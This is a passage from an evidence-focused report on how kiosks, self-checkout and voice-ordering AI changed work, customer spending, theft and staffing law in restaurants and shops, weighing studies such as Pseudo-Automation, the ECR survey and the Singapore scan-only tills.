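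The evidence that cashiers moved into this work comes from McDonald's. In Business Insider's *McDonald's shoots down fears it is planning to replace cashiers with kiosks*, a company spokeswoman said in 2017 that kiosks were "not a labor replacement" and let restaurants move "back-of-the-house positions" into table service and helping guests. The wording is odd because back-of-the-house jobs are in the kitchen, and kiosks take over work at the counter. If kiosks also made kitchens busier, as Meyersohn reported, restaurants had little reason to move people out of the kitchen.

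Business Insider also cites an analyst at the investment bank Cowen, who found that sales at remodeled McDonald's restaurants rose 5% to 6% in the first year and 2% in the second. The total of 7% or 8% is less than the 11% needed to replace the order-taker's job in the earlier example of a restaurant with ten workers, and the remodeling included more than kiosks. Panera itself forecast that it would add more than 10,000 café and delivery jobs by the end of 2017, but those jobs were to come from expanding delivery.

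McDonald's does have a job called "guest experience lead", which involves helping customers with the kiosks. *Guest Experience Lead (GEL)*, a 2022 McDonald's job advertisement from a franchisee in Memphis, lists seven duties. One is helping with the kiosks, and the others include greeting guests, checking on them once they have their food, and making sure children get a treat. The advertisement doesn't show how many restaurants fill the role or whether the people in it used to be cashiers.

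It promises "feel-good moments", but some workers describe the role differently. *The Seamless Customer Experience* (Gonzalez, 2025), a University of Chicago master's thesis, quotes a McDonald's employee who said on Reddit that the crew fought "tooth and nail" to avoid being stationed at the kiosks, where angry customers told them off. Another Reddit user preferred kiosk orders because people at the register took so long to decide. The thesis relies on forum posts and a few interviews, so it can show that both reactions exist but not which is more common.

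University of Hamburg research independently supports the claim that kiosk orders are larger. *Human or machine*, the university's interview about the research, says that kiosks always offer extra items and that customers feel less embarrassed about ordering unhealthy food from a screen. Kiosk orders contained 32% more sugar and 42% more trans fats. These figures don't measure kitchen hours, since a large soda adds a lot of sugar but takes only seconds to pour.

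App and delivery orders probably absorbed more labor. Goolsbee and colleagues found that the use of delivery apps jumped when short restaurant visits did, and stayed high. Workers have to bag those orders and hand them over. A Starbucks barista told Gonzalez that his café could receive 50 to 60 digital orders at peak times, while customers in front of him waited 20 minutes for a coffee. But Starbucks made little use of kiosks, so this work would have arrived without them. Kiosks may have freed people to do it, as the analyst RJ Hottovy believes, but nobody seems to have measured how many hours moved.

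| Where restaurants say the hours went | Evidence from outside the companies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking larger orders | Research finding larger kiosk orders | Extra kitchen hours |
| App and delivery pickups | Phone and app data, an analyst's opinion, workers' accounts | Any link to hours saved by kiosks |
| Table service | None beyond reports of company statements | Number of workers and hours |
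| Helping customers at kiosks | Workers' posts | Number of workers and hours |

Some of the extra work may have fallen on the existing staff. Goolsbee and colleagues found that the number of customer visits per worker rose after the pandemic, and that the average American restaurant had 17.9 employees in 2022, down from 19.0 in 2019. Takeout customers don't leave tables to wipe, so more visits per worker don't necessarily mean a harder shift.

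Companies' records of how fast their staff work may also mislead. A former McDonald's worker told Gonzalez that managers photographed the list of orders, cleared it from the screen to stop the clock, and then made the food.

### From scanning groceries to watching customers

The best account of the new work in shops comes from cashiers. Moradi, Levy and Cheyre use the term "pseudo-automation" for substituting customers for employees. For *Pseudo-Automation* (2025), they interviewed 22 current and former cashiers in 15 American states. All had worked with self-checkout for at least a year and had also worked at ordinary tills in the same store.

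The researchers found the first ten participants through a workers' rights organization and a Reddit forum called "retailhell". Because these people might be unusually dissatisfied, the researchers recruited another twelve through a Facebook advertisement aimed at retail workers. Both groups said much the same, which is some reassurance, though people who answer advertisements may have strong views too.

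An ordinary cashier serves one customer at a time, whereas an attendant may have to watch six or seven. Several can need help at once, and then half an hour can pass when nobody does. Some of the cashiers enjoyed the variety and the breaks, while others were bored or found the busy periods stressful.

Conversations with customers also changed. Most sales at an ordinary till go smoothly, but an attendant usually meets a customer because something has gone wrong. A barcode won't scan, the customer is buying beer, or there is unpaid-for meat under the bags. One grocery cashier described two confrontations from that same day. In one, a customer who had asked for help with the wrong kind of lemons started swearing when the cashier mentioned two unscanned items in the bag.

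Stores generally told workers to report suspected theft rather than intervene, but still expected them to deter it. Moradi and colleagues describe two ways cashiers avoided accusing anyone: they blamed the machine, or they offered so much help that a would-be thief gave up. For example, a cashier might tell someone who had walked out without paying that the card hadn't gone through. A more accurate machine could make this part of the job harder, because blaming a glitch works only while customers believe the machines make mistakes.

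Full carts and awkward purchases still went to staffed tills. Some cashiers found this more tiring, especially where managers timed them. Larger purchases also shifted to staffed tills in the Korean office-supply shops in the previous section, where the average purchase at those tills rose by 7.4%. But each cashier there also handled 9.9% fewer transactions, so the total value of goods each one handled fell by about 3%. Having fewer transactions could make up for each one being harder.

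The interviews also include a clear case of a machine replacing a worker without a layoff. A store manager at a military base asked to replace an employee who had retired, but got a self-checkout machine instead. The general manager joked, "Here's your third employee." At a health-food chain, by contrast, the budget for checkout staff fell but nobody lost hours, because the store had never managed to hire enough people to spend it all. Twenty of the 22 interviewees were still working as cashiers, so the study mostly misses people the machines pushed out.

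### How many machines can one person watch?

A much larger survey suggests that many attendants have too much to watch. ECR Retail Loss' *Working on the ‘Front Line’ of Retail Self-checkout* (2022) collected answers from 6,170 attendants at nine large retailers in Europe, the United States and Australia. ECR Retail Loss is an industry group that studies stock lost to theft, mistakes or damage.

Among the attendants surveyed, 59% usually worked alone, and 38% of that group supervised seven or more machines. A quarter of all those surveyed said they couldn't monitor their machines properly, and another 38% said they could do so only when the store was quiet. About a third said violence or verbal abuse happened at least weekly.

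| Machines | Share of solo attendants who supervise this many | Share of attendants who say this is the most they can manage well |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 28% | 53% |
| 5–6 | 34% | 31% |
| 7–8 | 22% | 10% |
| 9 or more | 16% | 6% |

Adding attendants quickly uses up the labor that the machines save. In the earlier example, a store that moves half of its sales to self-checkout saves 34 paid hours a day with one attendant. A second attendant for all 16 opening hours would cut the saving to 18 hours.

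Training seems to have become shorter. In the group's 2011 survey, two-thirds of attendants had received at least a day of training. In 2022, about a third of those with any training had received only an hour or so. Attendants with longer training were more likely to say they could cope.

The sample is large but unrepresentative. Retailers volunteered to take part, and a single company supplied half of the answers. Everseen, which sells checkout-monitoring software, paid for part of the research and so had an interest in findings about theft and overstretched staff. The survey also has no comparison group of ordinary cashiers, who get abused by customers too.

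### Understaffing and rude customers

The Shift Project, a survey of American service workers run from Harvard and the University of California, San Francisco, allows a comparison between stores with and without self-checkout. For *Please Wait, Help is on the Way*, Nayun Eom and Daniel Schneider asked workers at large chains how often there were too few people to get all the work done. In stores with self-checkout, 29% of workers answered "always", compared with 23% in stores without it. Including those who answered "often", the figures were 61% and 52%. The analysis covers 14,778 workers and adjusts for differences in age, education, job tenure, hourly wage, scheduling and several other characteristics.

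Workers in stores with self-checkout were also 14% more likely to say that customers rarely or never treated them with respect, and 12% more likely to say that customers often or always bullied them. These differences are relative: if 15% of workers in other stores reported disrespect, for example, about 17% would in stores with self-checkout.

Eom and Schneider suggest that self-checkout leads to understaffing, which makes customers rude. By their figures, understaffing would explain only part of the difference in reported disrespect. About 26% of workers in stores that were always understaffed reported disrespect, compared with 12% in other stores, a gap of 14 percentage points. Self-checkout was associated with a six-point increase in constant understaffing, which would account for less than one point of the difference (14% of six). The rest could come from customers' annoyance with the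 machines or from other differences between the stores.

The survey can't establish that self-checkout caused any of this. Nobody assigned machines to stores at random, and the Shift Project didn't follow the same stores before and after installation. The understaffing may have come first, since a store that can't find enough cashiers has a good reason to buy machines. Many of the cashiers interviewed for *Pseudo-Automation* said their stores had been short of staff before self-checkout arrived.

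Reported understaffing also varies widely by chain. Only 3% of Trader Joe's workers said their store was always understaffed, compared with 47% at CVS. Eom and Schneider don't list the employer or how busy the store is among their adjustments. If chains that keep staffing low are also more likely to use self-checkout, understaffing and self-checkout will be correlated even if the machines don't affect staffing.

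Recruiting workers through Facebook and Instagram advertisements creates a separate problem, because those with complaints may be more willing to answer. The researchers can weight the answers to match the workforce in age, sex, race and education, but not in how annoyed workers are. If annoyed workers in both kinds of store were equally likely to answer, the survey would overstate understaffing in both but might still get the difference between them about right. If frustration with self-checkout itself prompted people to respond, the survey would exaggerate the difference.

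### When the machine takes only the payment

One supermarket chain in Singapore has "scan-only" tills, where a cashier still scans and packs the groceries but the customer pays at a machine. Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, tested the effect of these tills in four stores that also had conventional ones. Managers moved cashiers between the two kinds daily, and the data cover about 152,000 transactions by 38 cashiers over 38 days.

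In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

log(items scanned per minute) = β × scan-only till + cashier effect + time effect

The equation compares each cashier's scanning speed when she takes payment with her speed when she doesn't, adjusting for busy hours and days. Cashiers scanned about 11% faster when they didn't have to take payment (β = 0.109).

Cashiers scanned faster once they stopped taking payment, which is surprising because scanning itself hadn't changed. Gong and Png argue that effort on one task makes effort on another harder, partly because switching between them is mentally tiring. At ordinary tills, cashiers who scanned 1% faster took about 0.66% longer to collect payment. Cashiers who no longer took payment could put more effort into scanning. Slower cashiers improved the most, as the theory predicts.

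Pay doesn't explain the extra speed, since cashiers earned a monthly wage and a bonus that depended on the whole company's profit. The study measured speed rather than effort, though, and fewer interruptions might let someone scan faster without trying harder.

The result depends on adjusting for other differences in the comparison. In the simple averages, cashiers scanned slightly more slowly at the scan-only tills, which Gong and Png attribute to a few extreme values. Rotating the cashiers makes the adjusted estimate more credible than the averages, but customers could still choose their till, and the chain wouldn't share customer data.

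At an ordinary till, scanning and packing took about 32 seconds per customer and payment about 8. At a scan-only till, the cashier needed about 28 seconds in total, so one till could handle 39% more customers. The number of customers served per hour rose by only about 21%, perhaps because cashiers sometimes had nobody to serve. Managers closed tills when the store was quiet and sent the cashiers to pack groceries or stock shelves. The study doesn't measure whether the chain later employed fewer people.

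The cashiers seem to have liked the change. *Automation, Deskilling, and Labor Supply* (Ong and Png, 2019) found that they valued it at 4.1% of their wages, about 60 cents an hour for someone earning $15, and were willing to work 11% more. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* found that cashiers' heart rates were 3.5% lower with the scan-only design, which suggests that faster scanning didn't simply make the job harder.

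One likely reason is that taking cash is stressful. Png told NUS Business School (2021) that cashiers often have to make up any shortfall in the till with their own money. A machine that counts the money removes that risk.

### Work that leaves the payroll

The unpaid work that shoppers take on can be as large as the store's saving. Suppose 2,000 purchases a day move to self-checkout, and each takes the shopper a minute and a half instead of the one minute a cashier needed. The store saves 33 cashier-hours but uses 16 attendant-hours, a net saving of about 17 paid hours. Shoppers spend almost 17 more hours checking out than they would with a cashier. Pay and productivity figures would show only the hours the store saved.

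If each shopper also waited 30 seconds less in the queue, the extra 17 hours would disappear. Most people would probably rather spend a minute scanning than a minute standing in line.

Work can move back to employees as well. Andrejevic and Podkalicka (2025), in *Workers in Transition*, interviewed 30 Australian retail and warehouse workers in 2022 and 2023. They point out that self-checkout shifts scanning and bagging to shoppers, while online grocery orders shift the work of collecting items from the shelves back to staff. A supermarket with both can therefore employ fewer cashiers and more order pickers.

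The shop workers' union supported the study, and 16 of the interviewees had ties to the union, so complaints may be overrepresented. Still, one worker who supervised self-checkout tracked her steps and found she walked five kilometers in an eight-hour shift, all within an area of 19 by 30 floor tiles.

Other work moves to people the restaurant or shop doesn't employ. Delivery drivers make the trip customers used to make. Goolsbee and colleagues found that drivers' use of delivery apps surged along with customers' use. A restaurant that relies on these drivers can sell more meals per employee, but that measure excludes the drivers' time.

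The workers may even be in another country. At Amazon's Just Walk Out stores, cameras detect what shoppers take. Moradi and colleagues cite a report that about 1,000 people in India manually reviewed roughly 70% of the stores' transactions in 2022. Amazon denied that these workers watched shoppers remotely and said they labeled data for the AI. Some voice-ordering AI has also relied on remote workers.

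### Better jobs, harder jobs or fewer hours?

The evidence that automation improves jobs comes mainly from Singapore, where the machine took over a task that cashiers disliked and left them with steady work. Self-checkout, by contrast, takes over the easy purchases and leaves staff with faults, age checks and suspicious customers. Which tasks a machine takes over may matter more to workers than how much of the job it takes over, though a handful of studies is weak evidence for a general rule.

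The same concern has come up with AI. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) asks whether call-center staff will be left with a stream of "harder, more draining exceptions" once software handles the simple calls, but acknowledges that there is little evidence yet.

If attendants do have a harder job, the Shift Project comparison can't show whether they earn more for it, because it adjusts for hourly wages. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Schneider said his research on older service workers found no evidence that technology such as self-checkout made them more satisfied or more likely to stay. Part-time workers in Korean restaurants with kiosks earned less per month, though kiosks may not have been the reason.

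Evidence that self-service reduced staff hours is mostly anecdotal. A retail manager told Brookings that self-checkout had "eliminated four jobs", and the military store never replaced its third employee. These accounts are believable, but they can't show how common such cuts are. Claims that all the affected workers moved to better work are no easier to verify, and they often come from the companies that made the changes.

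How much workers gain may depend on how badly their employer needs them. When the Singapore chain introduced its new tills in 2015, the government had tightened its rules on foreign workers, and the chain wanted to make the job attractive to locals. American grocers now have less reason to do the same, because their labor shortage has eased.

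## How did customers respond, and why did some businesses reverse?

Self-service pays off only if customers use the machines, keep coming back and pay for what they take. Restaurant customers who order at a kiosk spend more.

### Bigger orders at the screen

The University of Hamburg team cited earlier used transaction data from 20 fast-food restaurants where customers could order from a kiosk or an employee. Kiosk customers spent 14% more on average in one of its two studies and 16% more in the other.

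Some of that gap may come from who uses kiosks. A parent ordering for four children might prefer a screen, and that order would be large at the counter too. In *The Effect of Order Kiosks on Purchase Behavior*, Widdecke and Gedenk (2019) tried to correct for this with propensity score matching, which compares kiosk orders with counter orders that looked equally likely to be placed at a kiosk. They still found 13% higher spending per kiosk order, though they studied only one restaurant. Matching can adjust only for recorded factors, and sales records may not include how many people are sharing a meal.

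Even a smaller effect would matter to an owner. If half of a restaurant's orders moved to kiosks and each grew by 13%, total sales would rise by 6.5%. In the earlier break-even example, a 1% rise covered the cost of the kiosks even with no labor savings.

A study of Swedish liquor stores provides separate evidence for one of the Hamburg team's explanations, that customers feel less embarrassed when they don't have to order from a person. The World Economic Forum's *How self-service influences customer behaviour* (2015) describes the study, which covered more than a million transactions at 14 stores that switched to self-service at different times between 1991 and 1995. The market share of the products with the hardest names to pronounce rose 8.4% after the switch, so a product with 10% of sales would have gone to about 10.8%. Customers could buy the same bottles as before but no longer had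 to say the names to a clerk.

### A queue behind the screen

At a kiosk, customers may feel less judged by staff but more rushed by the people behind them. Temple University (2024) announced that customers feel more stress and order less food at kiosks when a line forms. *Lined up?* (Lee and Lu, 2023), the study behind the announcement, reports three online experiments with American adults, and its results are weaker than the announcement suggests.

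In the first experiment, 200 people imagined ordering from a kiosk or an employee, with or without a queue behind them. The queue made them want to order faster, spend less and stick to familiar dishes. The pressure to order fast and choose familiar dishes was stronger at kiosks, but the effect on planned spending did not differ significantly between kiosks and employees.

In the second experiment, 254 people ordered on a website built to look like a kiosk. Those told that others were waiting ordered food worth $15.41 on average, 14% less than the $17.92 average for those without a queue. They also took 92 seconds instead of 108, although that difference was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. None of the participants ordered from an employee, paid for the food or ate it.

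A pop-up message saying the restaurant took responsibility for any delay weakened the effect. This fits Lee and Lu's explanation that people at a kiosk feel responsible for the wait. In the third experiment, with 371 people, one line feeding several kiosks also put less pressure on customers than a separate line for each kiosk.

The Hamburg data come from working restaurants, so the higher spending there already reflects any orders that customers cut short because of queues. Queues probably reduce the gain from kiosks at busy times but don't seem to cancel it.

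### Do shoppers prefer a cashier?

Self-checkout gives shops little chance to sell extras, such as the additional fries a kiosk might offer, because shoppers have already chosen their goods. A shop's main concern is whether customers return. Nusrat and Huang (2024) conclude in *Feeling rewarded and entitled to be served* that customers are more loyal to a store when a cashier serves them.

Drexel University's *Does Self-Checkout Impact Grocery Store Loyalty?* describes the article's five studies. *Entitled to Be Served*, an earlier conference paper (Nusrat and Huang, 2021), gives figures for what appear to be the first four. Higher scores mean a better opinion of the store.

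| Study | Participants | What they did | Measure | Cashier | Self-checkout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 online | Recalled their latest grocery trip | Felt like a valued customer | 5.79 | 5.37 |
| 2 | 180 students | Imagined buying 15 items | Willing to return | 5.13 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 240 online | Imagined shopping in the pandemic | Willing to return | 6.01 | 5.73 |
| 4 | 423 online | Imagined buying 18 or 6 items (scores for 18) | Willing to return | 5.92 | 5.68 |

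In the fourth study, the gap was significant only at the 10% level for 18 items and was not significant for six. Huang has said the effect is strongest above about 15 items, but the studies don't establish a threshold that precisely. The fourth compared only two basket sizes, and the second found a clear effect at exactly 15.

In the fifth study, participants read either a neutral passage about trees or one about how rewarding it can be to complete a task yourself. They went to a supermarket within five days, uploaded the receipt and answered questions about loyalty. Among participants who read the passage about completing a task yourself, self-checkout users were about as loyal as people who used a cashier. The researchers assigned the passages at random, but shoppers chose their own checkout.

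All five studies rely on what people said about returning, and none tracked whether they did. Participants in the middle three also had to imagine using an assigned checkout, whereas most shoppers choose. Someone who picks a machine to avoid a queue may be happier than a participant assigned to one. The results apply best to stores that close their staffed tills, leaving shoppers with full carts no alternative.

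Surveys by companies that sell the machines report more favorable views. NCR Voyix, which makes self-checkout machines, found that 43% of consumers preferred them to traditional checkout, according to Coupons in the News (2024). The company has an interest in a high figure, but even in its survey, fewer than half of consumers preferred self-checkout.

### Customers who struggle with the machines

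Averages can hide customers who can't use a machine at all. South Korea's health ministry surveyed 540 disabled people in late 2024 and early 2025 (*Most disabled users still find self-service kiosks difficult to use, says survey*, Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025). Only 277 had used kiosks, and 58% of those had trouble. Ordering kiosks caused the most difficulty, well ahead of self-checkout and ticket machines. About 72% of blind respondents and 62% of wheelchair users preferred to order from a person.

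The most common reason for difficulty was pressure from people waiting in line, cited by 54%, about twice the share who had trouble finding buttons or following menus. Lee and Lu's participants only imagined the queue, so these answers from people who had stood in front of one are useful support for their finding. Because of this pressure, larger type and better menus will solve only part of the problem.

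Korea now requires accessible kiosks. The rule covered businesses with at least 100 employees from July 2024 and smaller ones from January 2025, but kiosks already in place had until January 2026 (Waters, Moon and Bae, 2024, *Ensuring kiosk accessibility for individuals with disabilities*). Businesses must make room for wheelchairs, mark the floor so that blind customers can find the machine, and offer help by text, audio and sign language. A business that ignores a corrective order faces a fine of up to 30 million won.

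Waters and colleagues report that the country had about 450,000 self-service kiosks of all kinds in 2022, including machines for parking and office entry. By August 2025, suppliers had sold only 466 certified accessible kiosks, or roughly one for every thousand in use. Owners of one-person shops complained that they would have to replace their floors as well as their machines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Revising the Disability Discrimination Act to Alleviate Burdens on Small Self-Employed Businesses*.

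The government relented in August 2025, when the health ministry moved to exempt small businesses from installing the machines. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Federation of Micro Enterprises Welcomes Exemption from Mandatory Installation of Kiosks* reports that a small-business federation welcomed the change. Exempt businesses can instead provide an assistive device, a call bell or an employee who helps, according to KMA's *New Accessibility Mandate for Automated Kiosks* (2026), published on a kiosk industry site. Manufacturers must also make machines that support accessible use, and leasing companies can't refuse to rent them out without good reason, The Asia Business Daily reports.

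The exemption may suit many customers better than the rule. In the ministry's survey, 79% of people with visual impairments said staff support or a call bell would make kiosks more accessible, and 54% of those surveyed had nobody to help them. But a restaurant that keeps someone available to help saves fewer paid hours.

Older customers have some of the same difficulties, though there is less evidence about them. In *Bridging accessibility gaps in self-service environments with mobile conversational AI*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested software that lets people talk to their phone instead of using the screen. Everyone completed all six tasks unaided, but ordering took about four minutes on average, which is slow for someone with a queue behind them. The test was also small and used made-up scenarios.

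### Theft and honest mistakes

Self-checkout raises shrink, meaning stock lost to theft, scanning mistakes or damage, because customers record their own purchases. Some deliberately bag an item without scanning it or enter an expensive item as a cheap one. Others accidentally miss a barcode or choose the wrong kind of apple from the menu. Customers can also overpay by scanning an item twice, but they are more likely to notice an overcharge than an undercharge.

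Deliberate theft at self-checkout is hard to distinguish from honest mistakes. In a 2023 survey by the lending marketplace LendingTree, 15% of self-checkout users admitted to stealing deliberately and 21% said they had taken something by accident. People have good reason to describe a theft as an accident, so the 15% figure is probably too low. Neither figure measures the value of the goods taken.

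Audits are better evidence. In 2016, Adrian Beck and Matt Hopkins of the University of Leicester reported that across about a million audited shopping trips, customers left goods worth nearly 4% of sales unscanned. They mainly studied handheld scanners and phone apps, which let shoppers scan and bag goods as they walk around, so losses at fixed machines with an attendant may be lower.

Grabango, which sold a rival cashierless system, put losses in 2024 at 3.5% of sales at self-checkout and 0.21% at staffed tills, but it stood to gain from a large gap. Retailers surveyed for ECR Retail Loss in 2022 estimated that as much as 23% of their unexplained losses came from self-checkout. That figure doesn't show how much the machines added to losses, because a store that sends half its customers to self-checkout would have some losses there even if the machines added none.

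At the low end, Costco's finance chief, Richard Galanti, said shrink had risen by "a couple of basis points" over several years, in part because of self-checkout, KERO reported. If he meant a share of sales, that is about $2 more lost for every $10,000 sold. Costco sells only to members and checks receipts at the door, which most grocers don't.

Small differences in these rates can determine whether the machines save money. The store in the earlier example moved 2,000 purchases a day to self-checkout and saved a net of about 17 paid hours a day, or $255 at $15 an hour. If the average purchase is $20, the machines handle $40,000 of goods a day, and extra losses of just over 0.6% would cancel the labor saving. Losses at Costco's rate are trivial, but at 4% they would be about six times the saving.

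The calculation values stolen goods at shelf price, which overstates the store's cost, and it leaves out any added sales from shorter queues. Still, a retailer could easily have lost money overall despite saving on labor.

### Who reversed, and what they changed

CBS News' *Customers have soured on self-checkout* reported that by early 2024, some companies were removing machines and others were changing how they used them. Some restaurants and coffee shops have also reversed course. McDonald's, for example, decided in 2024 to end its test of voice-ordering AI with IBM. The table lists the best-known cases among shops and cafés.

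| Business | Date | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booths, a supermarket chain in northern England | November 2023 | Removed self-checkout from all but two stores | Customers found it slow, unreliable and impersonal |
| Walmart | 2023–2024 | Removed it from a handful of US stores | Feedback from staff and customers, and local shopping patterns |
| Target | March 2024 | Limited it to ten items at most of its nearly 2,000 stores and opened more staffed tills | Shorter waits |
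| Dollar General | First half of 2024 | Ended it in about 12,000 stores | Shrink |
| Amazon | April 2024 | Took cashierless technology out of its US Fresh supermarkets | Shoppers wanted to see prices and savings as they went |
| Starbucks | July 2025 | Said it would phase out 80 to 90 pickup-only stores in the following fiscal year | The format lacked warmth and human connection |

Dollar General's removal of self-checkout was by far the largest. Its stores are small and often have only two or three people working, so the front can be unattended while an employee stocks shelves. In late 2023, its chief executive, Todd Vasos, said the chain had come to rely too much on self-checkout, which should have been a secondary way to pay.

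The results support that diagnosis. In mid-2025, Dollar General reported that shrink was about one percentage point of sales lower than a year earlier. On annual sales of around $40 billion, that reduction would save about $400 million over a full year. The company had also cut the number of products it carried and worked to reduce staff turnover, so the machines account for only part of the improvement. But the drop is about fifty times the increase Costco reported, which suggests that losses depend heavily on supervision.

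Walmart was removing self-checkout machines in some places while adding them in others, according to Drexel University's account. After a store in Shrewsbury, Missouri, removed its machines, local police said that calls to the store had fallen by more than half. The removal may not explain the whole drop, since stores that remove machines because of theft probably tighten security in other ways too.

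Target kept its self-checkout machines but limited them to customers with ten items or fewer. This fits the Drexel finding that shoppers minded self-checkout when they had 18 items but not when they had six. Target said the limit was meant to speed up checkout, and that customers in its trial had found self-checkout twice as fast. A limit also makes theft easier to spot, since an attendant can check ten items at a glance, but Target didn't give that as a reason.

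Booths had little to gain from self-checkout. It has fewer than thirty stores and markets itself on service, and the two stores that kept the machines were in the Lake District, where tourists cause long queues. A chain that competes on price would have weighed the same complaints differently.

Amazon retreated further. Its Just Walk Out system used cameras and sensors, with help from the remote reviewers described earlier, to work out what each shopper had taken. In its Fresh supermarkets, Amazon replaced the system with carts that scan goods and show a running total, which are still a form of self-service. In January 2026 it announced that it would close its Fresh supermarkets and its smaller Amazon Go shops, saying it had not found the right economic model for expanding them. It continued to sell Just Walk Out to other businesses, such as stadiums and hospitals, where people buy a few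 things in a hurry.

The Fresh closures are poor evidence against cashierless technology, because those supermarkets had dropped it almost two years earlier. The Go shops are better evidence because they were built around it, but they could lose money on rent, sandwiches or remote labor even if the machines worked as intended.

Starbucks is the clearest example of a company restoring staff hours it had cut. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said in 2025 that the company had been wrong to remove labor in the hope that equipment would make up for it. Starbucks then committed about $500 million to additional staffing over a year. At $25 an hour including benefits, that pays for an average of about five and a half extra hours of work a day at each of its roughly 10,000 company-run American cafés.

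Starbucks dropped its shops that only took mobile orders but kept mobile ordering, which accounted for about three in ten of its US transactions. Customers who order ahead and sit down with their coffee still need a café, and someone has to make the drink either way.

### Laws that require staff

Some governments want to set by law how many employees must supervise self-checkout machines. Unions and their allies argue that more staff would reduce theft and protect workers, who report more incivility in stores with self-checkout. Retailers reply that the rules raise costs and lengthen queues.

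In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1446, one version of which would have allowed an employee to watch no more than two machines. The bill passed the state Senate but died in the Assembly. In 2025, the city of Long Beach passed its own ordinance, which requires at least one employee for every three machines and limits customers to 15 items.

Some stores responded by closing their self-checkout lanes. In August, Donegan (2026) explained in *Monday Morning Coffee*, a Long Beach newsletter, why the lanes had been closing. Closing them complies with the law, but unless the store then opens more staffed tills, it doesn't help cashiers and shoppers wait longer.

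Rhode Island went further in June 2026, becoming the first state to require a staffing ratio at self-checkout (Moran, 2026, *Rhode Island becomes first state to mandate staffing ratio for self-checkout*). The law takes effect in 2027, so it has no results yet. An earlier bill there would have given shoppers a 10% discount for scanning ten or more items themselves. Its sponsor, Megan Cotter, argued that customers who do a cashier's work should get something in return. Retailers opposed the bill, and it died in committee, according to Coupons in the News.

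PYMNTS's *Self-Checkout Rules Could Reshape Store Tech Spending* (2026) suggests that Rhode Island's self-checkout ratio could set a precedent for other states. Hughes's *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a San Francisco supervisor proposed requiring one human cashier for every three self-checkout machines in grocery stores and drugstores.

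A ratio of one to three is strict by current standards, but it is close to what about half of the attendants in the ECR Retail Loss survey said they could manage well.

A rule requiring one attendant for every three machines could also remove most of the reason to have the machines. The store in the earlier example has six, so it would need a second attendant, which reduced its saving from 34 paid hours a day to 18. That calculation assumed that half of its sales went through self-checkout. If only 17% did, a second attendant would make self-checkout more expensive than cashiers, and the store would do better to close half the machines or all of them.

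### Failure or adjustment?

Retailers are still buying self-checkout machines and shoppers are still using them, which suggests that self-checkout has not failed. In the Datos Insights and FMI figures given earlier, American deliveries recovered in 2025 after a dip while several of these chains were removing machines, and self-checkout's share of grocery transactions is slightly higher than in 2021.

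Even the largest removal was small compared with the number of new machines delivered. If Dollar General had two machines in each of its 12,000 stores, it switched off about 24,000, while suppliers delivered nearly 205,000 worldwide in 2024. Removals also get more attention than installations, because a supermarket that adds four machines rarely makes the news.

Most chains adjusted their use of self-checkout rather than abandoning it. They kept the machines for small baskets and put more staff near them or at ordinary tills. But at Dollar General, self-checkout was an expensive failure as the main way to pay. The machines scanned goods well, but the chain had counted the savings from cutting cashiers' hours and overlooked the losses that cashiers prevented by being there.

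## What has generative AI changed at the drive-through?

Kiosks stand inside restaurants, so customers who order from a car can't use them. The drive-through accounts for 70% of McDonald's US sales, according to PYMNTS. Until recently, a worker with a headset took nearly all of those orders. Voice-ordering AI can now take them in conversation, and customers don't have to learn to use a screen.

Only 6% of restaurants were using AI for customer orders, according to a February 2026 National Restaurant Association report cited by Restaurant Dive. But some large chains have moved well beyond small tests.

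### How voice ordering works

When a driver says, "A number two, no onions, and make it a large," the software has to turn that into the same entry a worker would have made on the till.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Software turns the sound from the microphone into text | Engine noise, a passenger talking, an unfamiliar accent |
| Matching | Software links the text to menu items and changes (one large combo meal, without onions) and asks for anything missing, such as the drink | It picks the wrong item, or adds something instead of swapping it |
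| Confirmation | Software reads the order back or shows it on a screen | The driver doesn't check it |
| Entry | Software sends the order to the till system, which adds up the price and tells the kitchen what to make | The item has sold out |
| Handoff | A worker takes over if the software gets stuck or the driver asks for a person | Nobody is free, or the software doesn't detect the problem |

A franchise owner's video of the new McDonald's system shows most of these steps. According to ABC News' *McDonald's testing new AI ordering technology at some drive-thrus* (2026), the software greets the customer, pauses to process any changes, and displays the final order and total before telling the driver to pull ahead.

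Generative AI mainly improved how the software matches a customer's words to an order. In a typical older system, programmers listed the requests they expected and the details each one needed, and the software could get stuck on an unexpected phrase. A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, has learned how people phrase things from large amounts of text, so it better handles a sentence like "Actually, make that two, and one without cheese", where the software has to work out what "that" means and change only one of the burgers.

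Newer systems are also more flexible. Drivers at the burger chain Checkers and Rally's can switch from English to Spanish halfway through an order, according to PYMNTS's *Checkers & Rally’s AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half* (2026). The franchise owner said the McDonald's system can respond to a customer who asks for "my usual".

A language model can still misunderstand an order, and it can't reliably recover a word that the microphone missed. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), one customer wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal but received both and paid for the extra side. Speech recognition has also improved over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the recent progress comes from language models.

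### Who has installed it, and who has refused

McDonald's began testing IBM's ordering software in 2021 and put it in more than 100 US restaurants, according to Tech Times UK's *McDonald's Gives AI Another Shot* (2026). It ended the test in June 2024. The company said there had been "successes to date" but that it wanted to explore voice ordering "more broadly" (Morris, 2024, *McDonald’s just fired its drive-thru AI and is turning to humans instead*). Customers had shared videos of botched orders, and unnamed sources told CNBC that the system struggled with accents and dialects, PYMNTS reported.

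McDonald's was dropping a supplier but still wanted to automate order-taking. It had already started working with Google in 2023, and their new system, ArchIQ, was in five US restaurants by June 2026. Its voice, nicknamed Archy, takes orders, while other parts track stock, help with staff schedules and weigh bags to catch missing items. McDonald's plans to start installing ArchIQ across the United States in 2027, according to PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* (2026).

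Wendy's has used its own system, FreshAI, since 2023. Fortune (2024) reported that service in the first test, in Columbus, was 22 seconds faster than the regional average. The restaurants chosen for the test may already have been faster than average. Wendy's was still developing its digital ordering in 2026, according to Fortune (2026), but there is no good recent count of restaurants using FreshAI.

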